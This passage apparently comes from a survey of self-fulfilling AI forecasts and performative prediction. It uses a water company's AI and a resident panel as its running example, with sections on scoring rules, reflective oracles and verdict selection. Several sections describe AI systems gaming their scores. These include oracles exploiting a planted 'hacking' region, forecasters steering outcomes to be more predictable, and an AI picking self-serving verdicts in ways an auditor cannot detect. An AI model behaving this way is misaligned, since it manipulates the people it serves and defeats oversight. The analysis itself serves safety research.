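Real residents also remember earlier forecasts, but the standard theory treats each model as the first one people have met. The survey describes a variant in which only part of the population responds to each new model. Suppose nine tenths of the panel's inclination carries over from the previous round and one tenth responds to the new forecast. If the residents start at 0.55 and hear a forecast of 0.65, the probability of a yes becomes 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.657, or about 0.56. That is below the boundary at 0.6, so the forecasts drift down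 to 0.1. With a simulated panel that has no memory, the forecasts would have risen from 0.65 to 0.9.

### Changing how the AI corrects itself

Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that, under certain conditions, the result of retraining for long enough does not depend on its starting point. He assumes that the outcome is the sum of a part that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and a fixed multiple of the model's prediction. Retraining with a suitable penalty on large predictions then converges in the direction of the independent part, even if the model's influence is much stronger.

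The wary panel has this form, with 0.8 as the independent part and −0.6 as the multiple. The deferential panel doesn't, because its curve bends. For a single probability, the theorem can't help choose among several verdicts. A straight line that stays between 0 and 1 cannot have a slope above 1, so a panel with a straight-line reaction has just one self-consistent verdict, unless it reproduces every forecast exactly. Hardt extends the result to some nonlinear responses, but the best-fitting prediction must still be a straight-line function of the current one.

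His paper also gives a shortcut for straight-line reactions. Each correction is then a fixed multiple of the one before, so the AI can calculate the end point from two corrections. For the wary panel, the corrections from 0.55 are −0.08 and +0.048, a ratio of −0.6, so the AI can go directly to 0.5.

If the AI used this shortcut on the deferential panel, starting from a forecast of 0.55, the first two corrections would be −0.0079 and −0.0092, and the formula would give 0.598. Starting from 0.65, it would give 0.593. If the AI repeated the calculation, its forecast would soon reach 0.6, the verdict that ordinary correction moves away from.

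Hardt uses the penalty to pull predictions towards zero, but a designer could choose any target. For the deferential panel, with a penalty a fifth as strong as the squared error, repeated forecasting ends at the same forecast from every starting point. That forecast is about 0.07 if the penalty pulls towards 0, exactly 0.4 if it pulls towards the blind verdict, and about 0.94 if it pulls towards 1. The penalty therefore replaces dependence on the starting point with dependence on the target. None of the three forecasts is self-consistent. After a forecast of 0.4, for example, the residents agree with probability 0.37.

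How designers score the AI can matter just as much. Suppose they penalise the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) instead of the squared difference. The best forecast is then 1 whenever yes is more likely than not, and 0 otherwise. Starting from the blind verdict of 0.55, this AI announces 1. The residents then agree with probability 0.964, so it announces 1 again and shuts the main. Designers who want honest probabilities would avoid this score, but an AI that can only answer "yes" or "no" behaves the same way.

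The residents' reasons shape the curve and so help determine which verdicts are self-consistent, but they don't determine where the AI starts, how it corrects itself or when it stops. Someone could reasonably argue that the AI should start at the blind verdict, 0.55, because it reflects the arguments without any influence from the AI. But that argument doesn't establish how the AI should proceed from there. Ordinary correction goes to 0.1, although the nearest self-consistent verdict is 0.6.

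### Three simulated oracles

An alignment researcher has simulated several designs of oracle, an AI that only answers questions, in a setting where each forecast affects the outcome. The oracle forecasts a number between −5 and 5, and its loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Outside a tiny region described below, the only self-consistent forecasts are −2 and 4. At −2, the slope of the outcome as a function of the forecast is 2, so that forecast is unstable. At 4, the slope is about −0.83, so that forecast is stable.

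Outcomes are also less predictable at the stable forecast. They have a standard deviation of 1 around the unstable forecast of −2 and a standard deviation of 4 around the stable forecast of 4, so the average loss is 1 at the unstable forecast and 16 at the stable one.

One oracle did not account for the effect of its forecasts on outcomes. It started at a random number and then forecast the average of all the outcomes it had seen. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps each, it ended at 4. In the rest it got stuck at −5, the lowest forecast allowed, where its loss was 9. It never settled at −2, even though the loss there was far lower. The split roughly matches the random starting points, since 30% of the range lies below −2. The oracle's loss was lower while it was still learning than after it had converged.

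A low-bandwidth oracle could choose only from the 11 whole numbers in the range. It spent 1,000 turns trying them all and then kept the one with the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in 49.7%. The two have the same expected loss, so the choice between them was random, but −3 is not self-consistent because the outcome is always −4 when the oracle forecasts −3.

A high-bandwidth oracle followed the same procedure with 101 values, spaced a tenth apart. It found a forecast of −2.5 with a loss of 0.25, but settled on 2.5, where the researcher had planted a tiny region with zero loss. The region represented answers that achieve perfect accuracy by hacking the system or tricking the person who reads them. The 11-value oracle missed it only because 2.5 was not on its list. Both oracles picked forecasts by their scores, unlike the first, which only corrected its mistakes. A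 fourth design avoided the loop by forecasting what would happen if its answer were erased.

The researcher drew the curve by hand to show these behaviours, so the percentages don't indicate how often real panels would produce them. But the first oracle's mistake is general, because an AI that only corrects its errors will almost never settle at an unstable verdict, however well that verdict scores on the AI's own measure of accuracy.

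Averaging past outcomes also gives the early ones a lot of influence. Suppose the water company's AI forecast this way using simulated deferential panels, each of which returns a yes or a no. The first panel hears a forecast of 0.55 and says yes with probability 0.54. If it says yes, the average so far is 1, so the AI forecasts 1 and the next panel says yes with probability 0.964. If it says no, the AI forecasts 0 and the next panel says yes with probability 0.054. The first vote, which is close to a coin toss, therefore largely determines which stable verdict the AI approaches.

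### When the forecast's influence is strong

The convergence condition only covers cases where the forecast weakly influences the outcome. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such restrictions "patently false in practice". For example, when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk is above some threshold, outcomes jump at that threshold. They also cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard once the influence is strong enough. This makes it at least as hard as finding equilibria in games, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

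This difficulty arises when a model has many parameters, and it would apply to panels that write texts or rank many options. Finding a self-consistent verdict is much easier when the forecast is a single probability. The AI can test a forecast of 0.5, see whether the residents' reaction is higher or lower, and keep halving the interval in which a self-consistent verdict must lie. On the deferential panel this leads to 0.1, because the reaction to 0.5 is below 0.5. If the AI had first tested 0.7, it would have found 0.9.

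Recent work avoids the difficulty by letting the forecaster randomise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any learning method whose total loss stays close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight will produce a stable mixture of models, however people react. A mixture is stable if drawing a model from it at random each time does at least as well as any single model would have done on the resulting data. Farina and Perdomo then find such mixtures with far fewer deployments, which grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the digits of accuracy required.

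For the panel that agrees when the forecast is below 0.5 and refuses otherwise, the AI could toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 0.499 and 0.5. Over many such panels, about half would say yes, and no fixed forecast would have scored noticeably better on the same outcomes. But each forecast would be wrong by about 0.5, so this method would be little help to an AI deciding whether to shut a single main.

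For the deferential panel, randomising gives the AI more options to choose from. An AI that announces 0.1 or 0.9 at random is correct whichever it announces, so every lottery between the two is a stable mixture, including one that picks 0.1 in 99 cases out of 100. Farina and Perdomo prove that the average of a mixture that meets a slightly stricter test is stable if the forecast's influence is weak enough, which for a panel means a slope of at most 1. The deferential panel exceeds that limit. An even lottery between 0.1 and 0.9 averages 0.5, but the residents react to a forecast of 0.5 with 0.484, so the average is not stable.

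### Oscillation and chaos

Repeated forecasting sometimes never settles. For the panel with the sharp rule at 0.5, the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, an example from Perdomo and colleagues. Even when errors in reading the forecast smooth the panel's reaction, the forecasts end up jumping between 0 and 1. If the AI moved its forecast only 2% of the way towards the observed reaction each round, the forecast would reach 0.5 within a few dozen rounds.

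Retraining can alternate forever even when people respond very weakly to the predictions, as Perdomo and colleagues show for a linear loss. The same can happen when an AI forecasts a panel's verdict with only a yes or no. Suppose the residents agree with probability 0.55 after a forecast of no and 0.45 after a forecast of yes. An AI that forecasts the more likely outcome will switch its answer every round, even though its forecast changes the probability by only 0.1.

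The forecasts can also be chaotic, meaning they wander without repeating and tiny differences in the starting forecast grow quickly. Suppose residents distrust confident forecasts in either direction, with g(p) = 4p(1 − p). They are certain to agree if the AI announces 0.5 and certain to refuse if it announces 0 or 1. The self-consistent verdicts are 0 and 0.75, both unstable. After ten rounds, an AI that started at 0.3 forecasts 0.04, and one that started at 0.301 forecasts 0.62.

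Repeated forecasting can fail to settle when a panel reacts to several AIs, even if it would settle with any one of them alone. If each of two AIs' forecasts moves the residents by −0.6 points per point, the combined slope is −1.2, and the errors grow when both AIs correct at once. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that Piliouras and Yu worked out when several forecasters who share one population converge and when they become chaotic. Kehrenberg and colleagues also report that Narang and colleagues studied a setting in which each forecaster has its own population but every forecast affects all the populations. Retraining in that setting leads to a single stable outcome if the losses are smooth and strongly curved and the reactions are weak enough.

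## Settling on a verdict by seeking accuracy or modelling oneself

An AI that only corrects its mistakes takes the residents' last reaction as given and moves its forecast towards it. A score-maximising predictor works out how the residents would react to each forecast it could make, then announces the one with the best expected accuracy score. Two of the simulated oracles described earlier chose their forecasts by score, and neither ended up at the forecast that error correction would have reached.

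The usual way to score a forecaster is with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Squared error is an example. If the AI announces p and the true chance of a yes is q, its expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

When q is fixed, the AI can only reduce the first term, and it does best by announcing p = q. But when the residents react to the forecast, q is g(p), so the choice of p affects both terms. The first term favours accuracy, while the second is smallest when q is close to 0 or 1 and so favours the forecast that makes the residents most predictable.

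For the deferential panel, the two terms are:

| Forecast p | True chance g(p) | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 0.55 | 0.542 | 0.000 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.036 |

The self-consistent verdicts 0.1 and 0.9 have the same loss, because residents who agree nine times in ten are as predictable as residents who refuse nine times in ten. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose between them. But the AI does not have to announce a self-consistent verdict, and its loss is lowest if it announces 1. The residents then agree with probability 0.964. The forecast is off by 3.6 percentage points, which adds very little to its loss, and the residents are easier to predict than at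 any of the three self-consistent verdicts. The AI therefore announces that the residents are certain to agree, and shuts the main.

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalizes false certainty much more. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the AI gave to the actual outcome, so an AI that announced 1 would have an infinite loss if the residents refused. Its best forecast is about 0.987, and the residents then agree with probability 0.957. The expected loss is 0.199, compared with 0.325 for a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9. The AI still predicts that the residents will agree, but it exaggerates less than it would under squared error.

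An AI scored by squared error forecasts a yes because residents follow a forecast of 1 slightly more reliably than a forecast of 0, which has nothing to do with water safety. Residents who hear a forecast of 1 refuse with probability 0.036, while those who hear a forecast of 0 agree with probability 0.054. If that second probability were 0.03, the AI would announce 0 and ask the duty engineer. The decision about the main thus depends on a difference of a few percentage points in how twelve people would respond to extreme forecasts that they have probably never heard.

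The exaggeration doesn't change the company's decision here, because 0.964 is also well above two thirds. It would if shutting a main against the panel's wishes meant a loss of 49 instead of 2, because the company should then act only when the probability of a yes is above 0.98. An announced forecast of 1 would exceed that threshold, but the true expected value of shutting the main would be 0.964 − 49 × 0.036, or about −0.8.

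### Why a proper score stops rewarding honesty

This problem isn't peculiar to the deferential panel. For squared error, calculus gives a simple condition for the best forecast, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1:

p − g(p) = g′(p)(p − ½).

The left side is the error in the forecast. The right side is zero only if the residents' reaction is flat at that point or the forecast is exactly one half, so in all other cases the best-scoring forecast is wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth family, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring.

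They also prove that the only self-consistent verdict need not be the forecast that scores best. For any strictly proper score (one under which only the true belief does best) and any verdict strictly between 0 and 1, some panel with a slope below 1 has that verdict as its only self-consistent one, yet another forecast scores better. The proof starts from a panel that reproduces every forecast exactly, so the AI can make any number true and would choose an extreme one. It then shifts the panel's reaction slightly towards the chosen verdict. Only that verdict is now self-consistent, but the extreme forecast is still almost correct and keeps nearly all of its scoring advantage.

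The wary panel is an exception because its only verdict is exactly 0.5. A slightly different wary panel, with g(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, has its only verdict at 0.6. A score-maximising AI would announce 0.575 to it. The residents agree more often when the forecast is lower, so their true chance of a yes rises to 0.6125. The AI gives up the exact accuracy of a 0.6 forecast to push the true chance further from one half, where the outcome is easier to predict. Its total loss falls from 0.24 to about 0.239.

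The errors can be much larger. Suppose the probability that a panel agrees rises by only half a point for each point the forecast rises, with g(p) = 0.26 + 0.5p. The only self-consistent verdict is 0.52, so an honest AI would ask the engineer. Under squared error, however, the AI's best forecast is 1. The residents then agree with probability 0.76, which is above two thirds, and the AI shuts the main. If the panel were slightly less favourable, with g(p) = 0.24 + 0.5p, the only self-consistent verdict would be just four points lower, at 0.48, but the best forecast would drop from 1 to 0.

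That example reaches the limit on how large the error can be. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under squared-error scoring, the error is at most the steepest slope times the forecast's distance from one half, and their simulations come right up to this limit when the slope is a half or less. For the logarithmic score the limit is about 0.22 times the slope, so a panel that moved a quarter of a point for each point the forecast moved could lead to an error of up to about 5.6 points.

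They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using 1,000 random linear reactions, and 948 of the runs finished. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 from the truth and 0.15 from the self-consistent forecast, measured as straight-line distances between lists of probabilities. The position of the self-consistent forecast mattered somewhat more than how strongly people reacted. The random reactions were not modelled on any real audience, so these results indicate only that sizeable errors don't require strange assumptions.

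### Repairing the score

For yes-or-no questions, designers can make the error as small as they like by choosing the right score. Oesterheld and colleagues use scores whose stakes grow exponentially with the forecast. With one such score, whose stakes grow by a factor of e for every percentage point, the AI would announce 0.926 to the deferential panel, and the residents would agree with probability 0.919. But the AI would care about seventeen million times more about a given error near two thirds than about the same error near one half, so training a real system this way would probably produce very poor forecasts near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of guarantee must have very uneven stakes. They also prove that no proper score gives the guarantee for three or more outcomes, which rules out this repair for panels that rank options or write texts.

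The repair also doesn't make the AI indifferent between verdicts. Under any strictly proper score, a self-consistent verdict that lies between two others never scores best, so the AI would never prefer 0.6 to both 0.1 and 0.9. Its choice between the outer two depends on the score. The exponential score above favours 0.9, while its mirror image, whose stakes grow as the forecast falls, would have the AI announce about 0.09. Both scores are proper, and the AI would be almost exactly honest on this panel under either, but one would lead to the main being shut and the other to the engineer being woken.

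Hudson (2025), a coauthor of that paper, offers a different repair in *Joint Scoring Rules*. The paper begins with a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for these patients is correct, because a forecast above 70% brings care that lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 70% or less leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the closest the AI can get to 90% without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

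Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other, so that each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If one of them makes the outcome more predictable, its rivals benefit just as much, so it gains nothing by steering the outcome. The decision-maker asks each predictor to forecast the outcome of every available action, then takes the action with the best forecast outcome. Hudson proves that honest forecasts are then an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities.

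The water company could use this by asking two AIs how likely the residents would be to say yes if it showed them a forecast of 0.1, and how likely if it showed them 0.9. Both AIs would answer correctly, and the company would then have to choose which forecast to show.

If the company didn't ask for conditional forecasts, competition between AIs would determine the verdict. Suppose two AIs each announce a forecast, the residents react to the average, and each AI's score is the other's squared error minus its own. If both announce 0.9, either can do better by switching to 0.1. The average falls to 0.5 and the residents agree with probability 0.484, which is closer to 0.1 than to 0.9. If both announce 0.1, neither gains by switching. Even a switch to 1 raises the average only to 0.55, and the residents then agree with probability 0.542, which is still closer to 0.1. So two competing AIs would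 settle on 0.1 and ask the engineer, while one AI maximising its own score announces 1 and shuts the main. This result assumes that residents average the forecasts, but it shows that the verdict can depend heavily on whether AIs compete, which looks like a technical detail.

Training a model only to fit past outcomes doesn't obviously produce an AI that takes its own influence into account. Hudson lists four ways it could still happen. The AI might search over possible forecasts and choose by expected score. Selection might favour models whose forecasts came true, as when companies drop the less accurate product. A model trained only on historical data might generalise to taking its influence into account once its forecasts began to affect outcomes. Or developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradual updating. The water company couldn't easily tell from the AI's record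 whether any of these had happened, because an AI that has only forecast things it couldn't affect behaves the same either way.

### Forecasting a world that contains the forecaster

Even an AI that ignores its influence on its score has to model itself, because an accurate picture of the residents includes the forecast they have heard. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as a game between two players, who could be two parts of one AI. One player chooses the forecast p and tries to match a belief q, while the other chooses q and tries to match the true reaction g(p). The game is in equilibrium, meaning neither player can improve alone, exactly when p = q = g(p), so its equilibria are the self-consistent verdicts. The deferential panel has three. If the forecasting player could move first and count on the belief to follow, it would become a score-maximising predictor again.

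An AI of this kind reports its true beliefs and doesn't choose among the verdicts to make the world more predictable, but something still determines which verdict it reports. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider an AI whose model of the world includes the system it runs on, but which doesn't recognise that system as itself. To predict the residents, it has to predict what that system will tell them, which means predicting a copy that is predicting another copy, and so on. A sophisticated AI might solve the whole regress at once and output a self-consistent forecast, but nobody would know in advance which one. They find this worrying, but think it may be safer than having an AI pick a verdict to serve some objective.

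They also suggest that designers could end the regress by substituting a fixed guess, or the output of a simpler predictor, wherever the AI's model of the world refers to its own forecast. The AI then has exactly one answer. On the deferential panel, however, that answer is close to the substitute. With a substitute of 0.55 the AI forecasts 0.542, and with a substitute of 0.8 it forecasts 0.814. The residents' curve is never more than 5.4 points from the diagonal, so whoever picks the substitute determines the forecast to within 5.4 points.

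Much of the discussion of self-modelling among alignment researchers grew out of a story by Abram Demski about the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine trained to predict whatever its users ask about. In the debate that followed, one participant imagined a user who often does what the machine predicts if they understand how. The machine learns that some of its predictions work well as suggestions and repeats them, which makes the user's behaviour more regular. Together they arrive at a self-consistent forecast, though neither is looking for one. A machine good enough to foresee this process could announce the end point straight away.

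People disagreed about whether the machine would ever treat itself as special. Some thought it would model itself like any other object, because its training data contain little about it. Others thought that a machine that has to predict its own output already contains the machinery to do so. Training tends to favour simpler models, and reusing that machinery is simpler than building a separate model of the same thing.

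The later post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that the machine can reach a self-consistent forecast whichever side is right. The machine need only believe that there is some predictor whose forecasts always come true, whether or not that predictor is itself. If it drafts a future in which that predictor forecasts one thing and another happens, the draft contradicts this belief, so the machine changes the forecast to match the outcome. The new forecast changes what people do, so the machine revises the outcome too, and it stops only when the two agree.

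The post also considers how the regress ends. Suppose the water company's AI simulates a slightly weaker copy of itself, which simulates a weaker copy still, until the innermost copy runs out of computing power and crashes. If the residents treat a crash like the absence of a forecast, the copy just above it predicts the blind verdict, 0.55. The next copy predicts how residents would react to 0.55, and so on, so each layer is equivalent to a round of repeated forecasting. One more layer can again turn a probable yes into a probable no, and the number of layers depends on how much memory the AI has. From outside, the whole process looks like a single forecast.

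### Reflective oracles

The regress is an old problem in game theory, where each player's best move depends on correctly predicting the other's. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs that could read and perfectly predict each other could not both play this game well, because the loser would have predicted the loss and shown the other side. If each tries to simulate the other, both run forever.

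Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve the problem mathematically by defining an oracle that answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. They prove that such an oracle exists, using a generalisation of the fixed-point theorems that the economists of the 1950s relied on. The oracle is an idealisation, since no ordinary computer program could implement it.

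Letting the oracle answer at random removes the paradoxes. A simulated panel might ask the oracle whether it is more likely than not to say yes, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the panel would always say no and the answer would be false. Always answering no would fail in the same way. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the panel says yes with probability exactly 0.5, and at that probability a random answer is allowed. This is the purest case of a wary panel, and it has one consistent answer.

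A panel could also ask the same question and do what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the panel always says yes, and if the oracle always answers no, the panel always says no, so either answer is true. Answering yes or no with equal probability also works. The definition therefore allows three equally legitimate oracles that differ about this panel. A further theorem in the paper shows that someone can fix the oracle's answer about this panel at any of the three values and then fill in its answers to every other question consistently.

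Fallenstein and colleagues show that players who use a reflective oracle to choose their best actions in a game always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. They also show that every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. The existence proof therefore guarantees that an AI and a panel which model each other perfectly can agree on a forecast, but it doesn't determine which one. Two predictors built on different reflective oracles could both be free of errors and still forecast different answers from the residents.

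The later paper *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) brings the idea closer to something computable. It constructs strategies that a program can approximate ever more closely, although it may be impossible to tell when the program has finished. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even when the players don't know which game they are in. If a game has several equilibria, the one they reach still depends on the details of the construction.

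### Which equilibrium do language models choose?

A real AI would pick a verdict through habits acquired in training, so the way current models behave in games with several equilibria is some evidence about what it would do. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't predict which of several equilibria players will reach. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by giving each equilibrium a salience score, which measures how much it stands out to a player, and calls the highest-scoring one the focal point. Players who share a sense of what stands out can coordinate without talking.

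*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two versions of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. In the standard version, each gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 2 if both hunt hares. If they split, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if a player thinks the other will do so with probability above two thirds. In the riskier version the payoffs, in the same order, are 5, 3, 0 and 4, and the threshold rises to three quarters. Both versions have a better equilibrium and a safer one, much as a hopeful and a gloomy forecast can both be self-consistent. The paper finds that models from different providers and generations diverge on cooperation. If that holds for stag hunts, the verdict an AI settled on would depend partly on which company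 made it and when.

The experiment closest to self-prediction used copies of the same model. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), each copy knew it was playing another copy, could not communicate, and had one move. In two-player games, both hosted models tested and several open-weight ones scored above the Nash baseline in most types of game and came close to the best joint result, especially when success meant choosing the same action. Having more actions did not clearly lower scores, and larger models were not reliably better. The open-weight models fell below the baseline in games where the players had to choose differently, and in the battle of the sexes, where both want to agree but each prefers a different option. In team games with three actions, most models scored below the baseline.

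An AI that tries to predict its own forecast is playing a matching game with a copy of itself, a kind of game these models played well. A simulated panel of twelve copies is more like the team games, which the models played badly. This evidence is indirect because none of the experiments asked a model to forecast a deliberation that would react to its forecast. Success at matching also doesn't show which option the copies would match on. For the water panel, "yes" might stand out because the question mentions permission, or "no" because refusing sounds cautious, and either could determine the verdict without the model considering the contaminated water.

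## Who gains discretion when several verdicts are possible

So far, the verdict on the deferential water panel has depended on the first forecast, the number of rounds, the scoring rule and the model's habits from training. Any of these can determine whether the AI shuts the main, though none of them concerns the water. Whoever controls them has discretion, the power to choose between verdicts that fit the question and the evidence equally well.

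Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, distinguished a strong sense of discretion from two weak ones. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced soldiers on patrol has discretion in one weak sense, because he must judge who they are, but his orders set the standard. An official whose decision nobody can review has discretion in the other weak sense. A sergeant who may take any five soldiers has it in the strong sense, because his orders contain no standard for choosing. Dworkin added that people can still criticise this sergeant for choosing out of spite.

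The water company's AI uses weak discretion when it estimates how the residents will react, because accuracy is the standard and the AI can fail to meet it. It may also have the final say, since the contamination is too urgent to allow time for a review. When it chooses between 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, it has strong discretion, because all three forecasts meet the standard perfectly.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) applies the same idea to the people who compare an AI's answers during training. Like judges, they work from principles that conflict or are vague. The paper defines alignment discretion as the margin they have to decide which answer is better. Clearer principles would shrink that margin, but better forecasting would not shrink the water AI's margin, because a perfect forecaster would find the same three verdicts.

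### What a record of accuracy can't reveal

For the deferential panel, the argument goes like this:

1. The company tells the AI to forecast the panel accurately and gives it no other instruction.
2. If the AI announces 0.1, the residents agree with probability 0.1. The same is true of 0.6 and 0.9, so all three announcements would be accurate.
3. The AI announces one of them, so something other than accuracy determined which.
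4. Whatever that was, the residents then behave as forecast, and anyone who compares the forecasts with the outcomes finds nothing wrong.

Suppose the company puts 200 questions to panels like this one. One AI tosses a coin each time to choose between 0.1 and 0.9. Another announces 0.9 whenever a yes would increase its own authority, and 0.1 whenever a yes would reduce it. About 90% of each AI's 0.9 forecasts end in a yes, as do about 10% of its 0.1 forecasts, so both have an average squared error of about 0.09.

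An auditor trying to catch an AI that favours its own authority would have to know which other verdicts were available on each question and whom each would have favoured. A consistent bias would then be easy to see, since a fair coin would pick the self-serving verdict 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. But an AI that chose by coin toss on 199 questions and deliberately picked the self-serving verdict on the most important one would leave no pattern.

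Philosophers of science have met a similar problem with reflexive predictions, which affect the events they describe. Kopec argues that such predictions cause serious difficulties for treating the outcome as evidence for or against the theory behind them. Rennick (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives a fictional example in which a town's fortune-teller tells an old man that he will be wearing red shoes on the day he meets his true love, so he wears red shoes every day. Her predictions come true because of what the villagers themselves do, though they don't realise it, so she would have been just as accurate if she had said blue.

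### Does the evidence favour one verdict?

David Velleman's "Epistemic Freedom" (1989) is about people deciding what to do, and Holton explains its main idea for students in *Free Will XV*. Velleman takes an intention to be a belief that makes itself true, so someone can affirm either of two incompatible claims about their own future and be right whichever they choose. He calls the future causally open if the present and the laws of nature don't settle what will happen, and epistemically open if they don't settle how someone must describe it to be correct. The water AI's code and data may have fixed its forecast long before it announces one, but the future is still epistemically open to it, because it would have been correct whether it forecast 0.1 or 0.9.

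Velleman's theory of intention is controversial. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* argues that accounts based on a lack of constraint by the evidence have trouble explaining why people feel free when they deliberate, and that not yet knowing what one will decide explains it better. But these disputes are about human intentions and the feeling of freedom. A forecast is a claim about the future on any theory, so the point about the AI holds however they are resolved.

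Reaber's *Rational Feedback* describes a case that involves no intentions. You think a woman can read your mind and will snap her fingers if and only if you believe that she will. You will be right whether or not you believe it, so theoretical rationality, which governs what to believe, seems not to settle whether you should.

*Another argument against uniqueness* uses cases with several self-consistent verdicts to argue against the thesis that a body of evidence never supports more than one rational attitude to a claim. It relies on the principle that you may rationally hold a belief that you know would be true if you held it, and extends this principle to degrees of belief. On that principle, the AI may adopt any of the three verdicts. Some critics reject the principle because they think the effects of holding a belief can't justify it. Others say the rules of evidence are for tracking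 facts that don't depend on the believer, so they don't govern self-fulfilling beliefs. Neither objection gives the AI a reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9.

A better objection is that the AI's evidence includes facts about itself. If it knows that its program starts from the blind verdict of 0.55 and corrects its errors, it can work out that it will announce 0.1, and then 0.1 is the one forecast that all its evidence supports. But this is only because somebody wrote the program that way. If the program started from 0.65, the same reasoning would support 0.9. So the AI may have no choice left when it forecasts, in which case the discretion belongs to whoever chose the program.

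### A lever for the system

When a predictor has several self-consistent answers, Heitzig writes, "whichever rule it uses to pick is a lever it could learn to pull". He objects that a predictor which picks one answer for the startup founder makes a decision about her world on grounds that were not in her question. A capable system could in principle bend such decisions towards outcomes it prefers, and he thinks hidden goals could plausibly emerge this way, so he would have the predictor report a set of probabilities instead of picking one.

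An AI can exploit this discretion without having a hidden goal. Suppose the water company's AI wants only to do what the panel would approve of. It can expect a payoff of 0.7 if the verdict is 0.9, and 0 at best if the verdict is 0.1 or 0.6. If it may choose among the three, it announces 0.9 and shuts the main. The residents, having heard the forecast, will probably approve. The AI has followed its instructions, but by choosing the forecast it has also shaped the panel that judges it.

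*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) studies the general form of this problem, in which an agent that is still learning its values can influence what it learns. In the paper's example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to cause deaths. It can produce one cake or three deaths. It can also ask which is right, and it has already deduced that the answer would be cake. The agent chooses not to ask, because asking would lead it to bake a cake and score 1, whereas if it stays uncertain it can cause three deaths for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

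Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics, under which no action by the agent may change the expected probability that a given value is the right one. For the water AI, the action is to announce p, and the panel then gives permission with probability g(p). The condition would therefore hold only if g were constant, which rules out every panel that reacts to forecasts. A milder version would compare only self-consistent forecasts. The wary panel would meet it, because 0.5 is its only self-consistent forecast, but the deferential panel would not, because its verdicts differ by 0.8.

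Armstrong also found that an agent can leave the average unchanged, as his condition requires, and still steer the answer by making it depend on some other fact. The water AI could announce 0.9 on half of its questions and 0.1 on the other half, keeping the average at 0.5, and still get a yes wherever a yes suited it. He closed this gap by requiring the condition to hold given any fact. An auditor would likewise have to check the questions where a yes suits the AI separately from the others.

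### Moving the choice out of the predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking this choice away from the part of the system that learns. In the proposed design, Scientist AI, a Predictor estimates probabilities and an outer program, the Scaffold, decides what to release. The Predictor would learn from a fixed set of data, and it could not be rewarded or penalized during training for the consequences of releasing its forecasts.

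The Predictor has to answer questions of the form "if the system releases the forecast q, how likely is a yes?" For the deferential panel the correct answer is 0.484 if q is 0.5, and 0.9 if q is 0.9. Every such question has a single correct answer given the Predictor's data and prior assumptions, and only a Predictor that gives all those answers has zero training loss. It therefore has no verdict to choose. The choice arises when the Scaffold looks for a forecast to release, which should satisfy

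q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Here y is the event, such as the panel saying yes, x is the background information, Q is the Predictor's probability, and Q̃ is the forecast that the system releases. The "do" marks the released forecast as an intervention, and Heitzig treats a predictor's report the same way. The condition is the equation g(p) = p, with the Predictor's estimate in place of the true reaction function. Bengio and colleagues note that several forecasts may satisfy it, or none. If none does, the Scaffold can release one that comes close.

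They require every choice outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. Acceptable criteria include how far a forecast is from meeting the condition above, the Predictor's training loss, its calibration on the fixed data, its results on a fixed set of tests, and its own estimates of harm. For example, the Scaffold may release the self-consistent forecast least likely to lead to a harmful event the designers specified.

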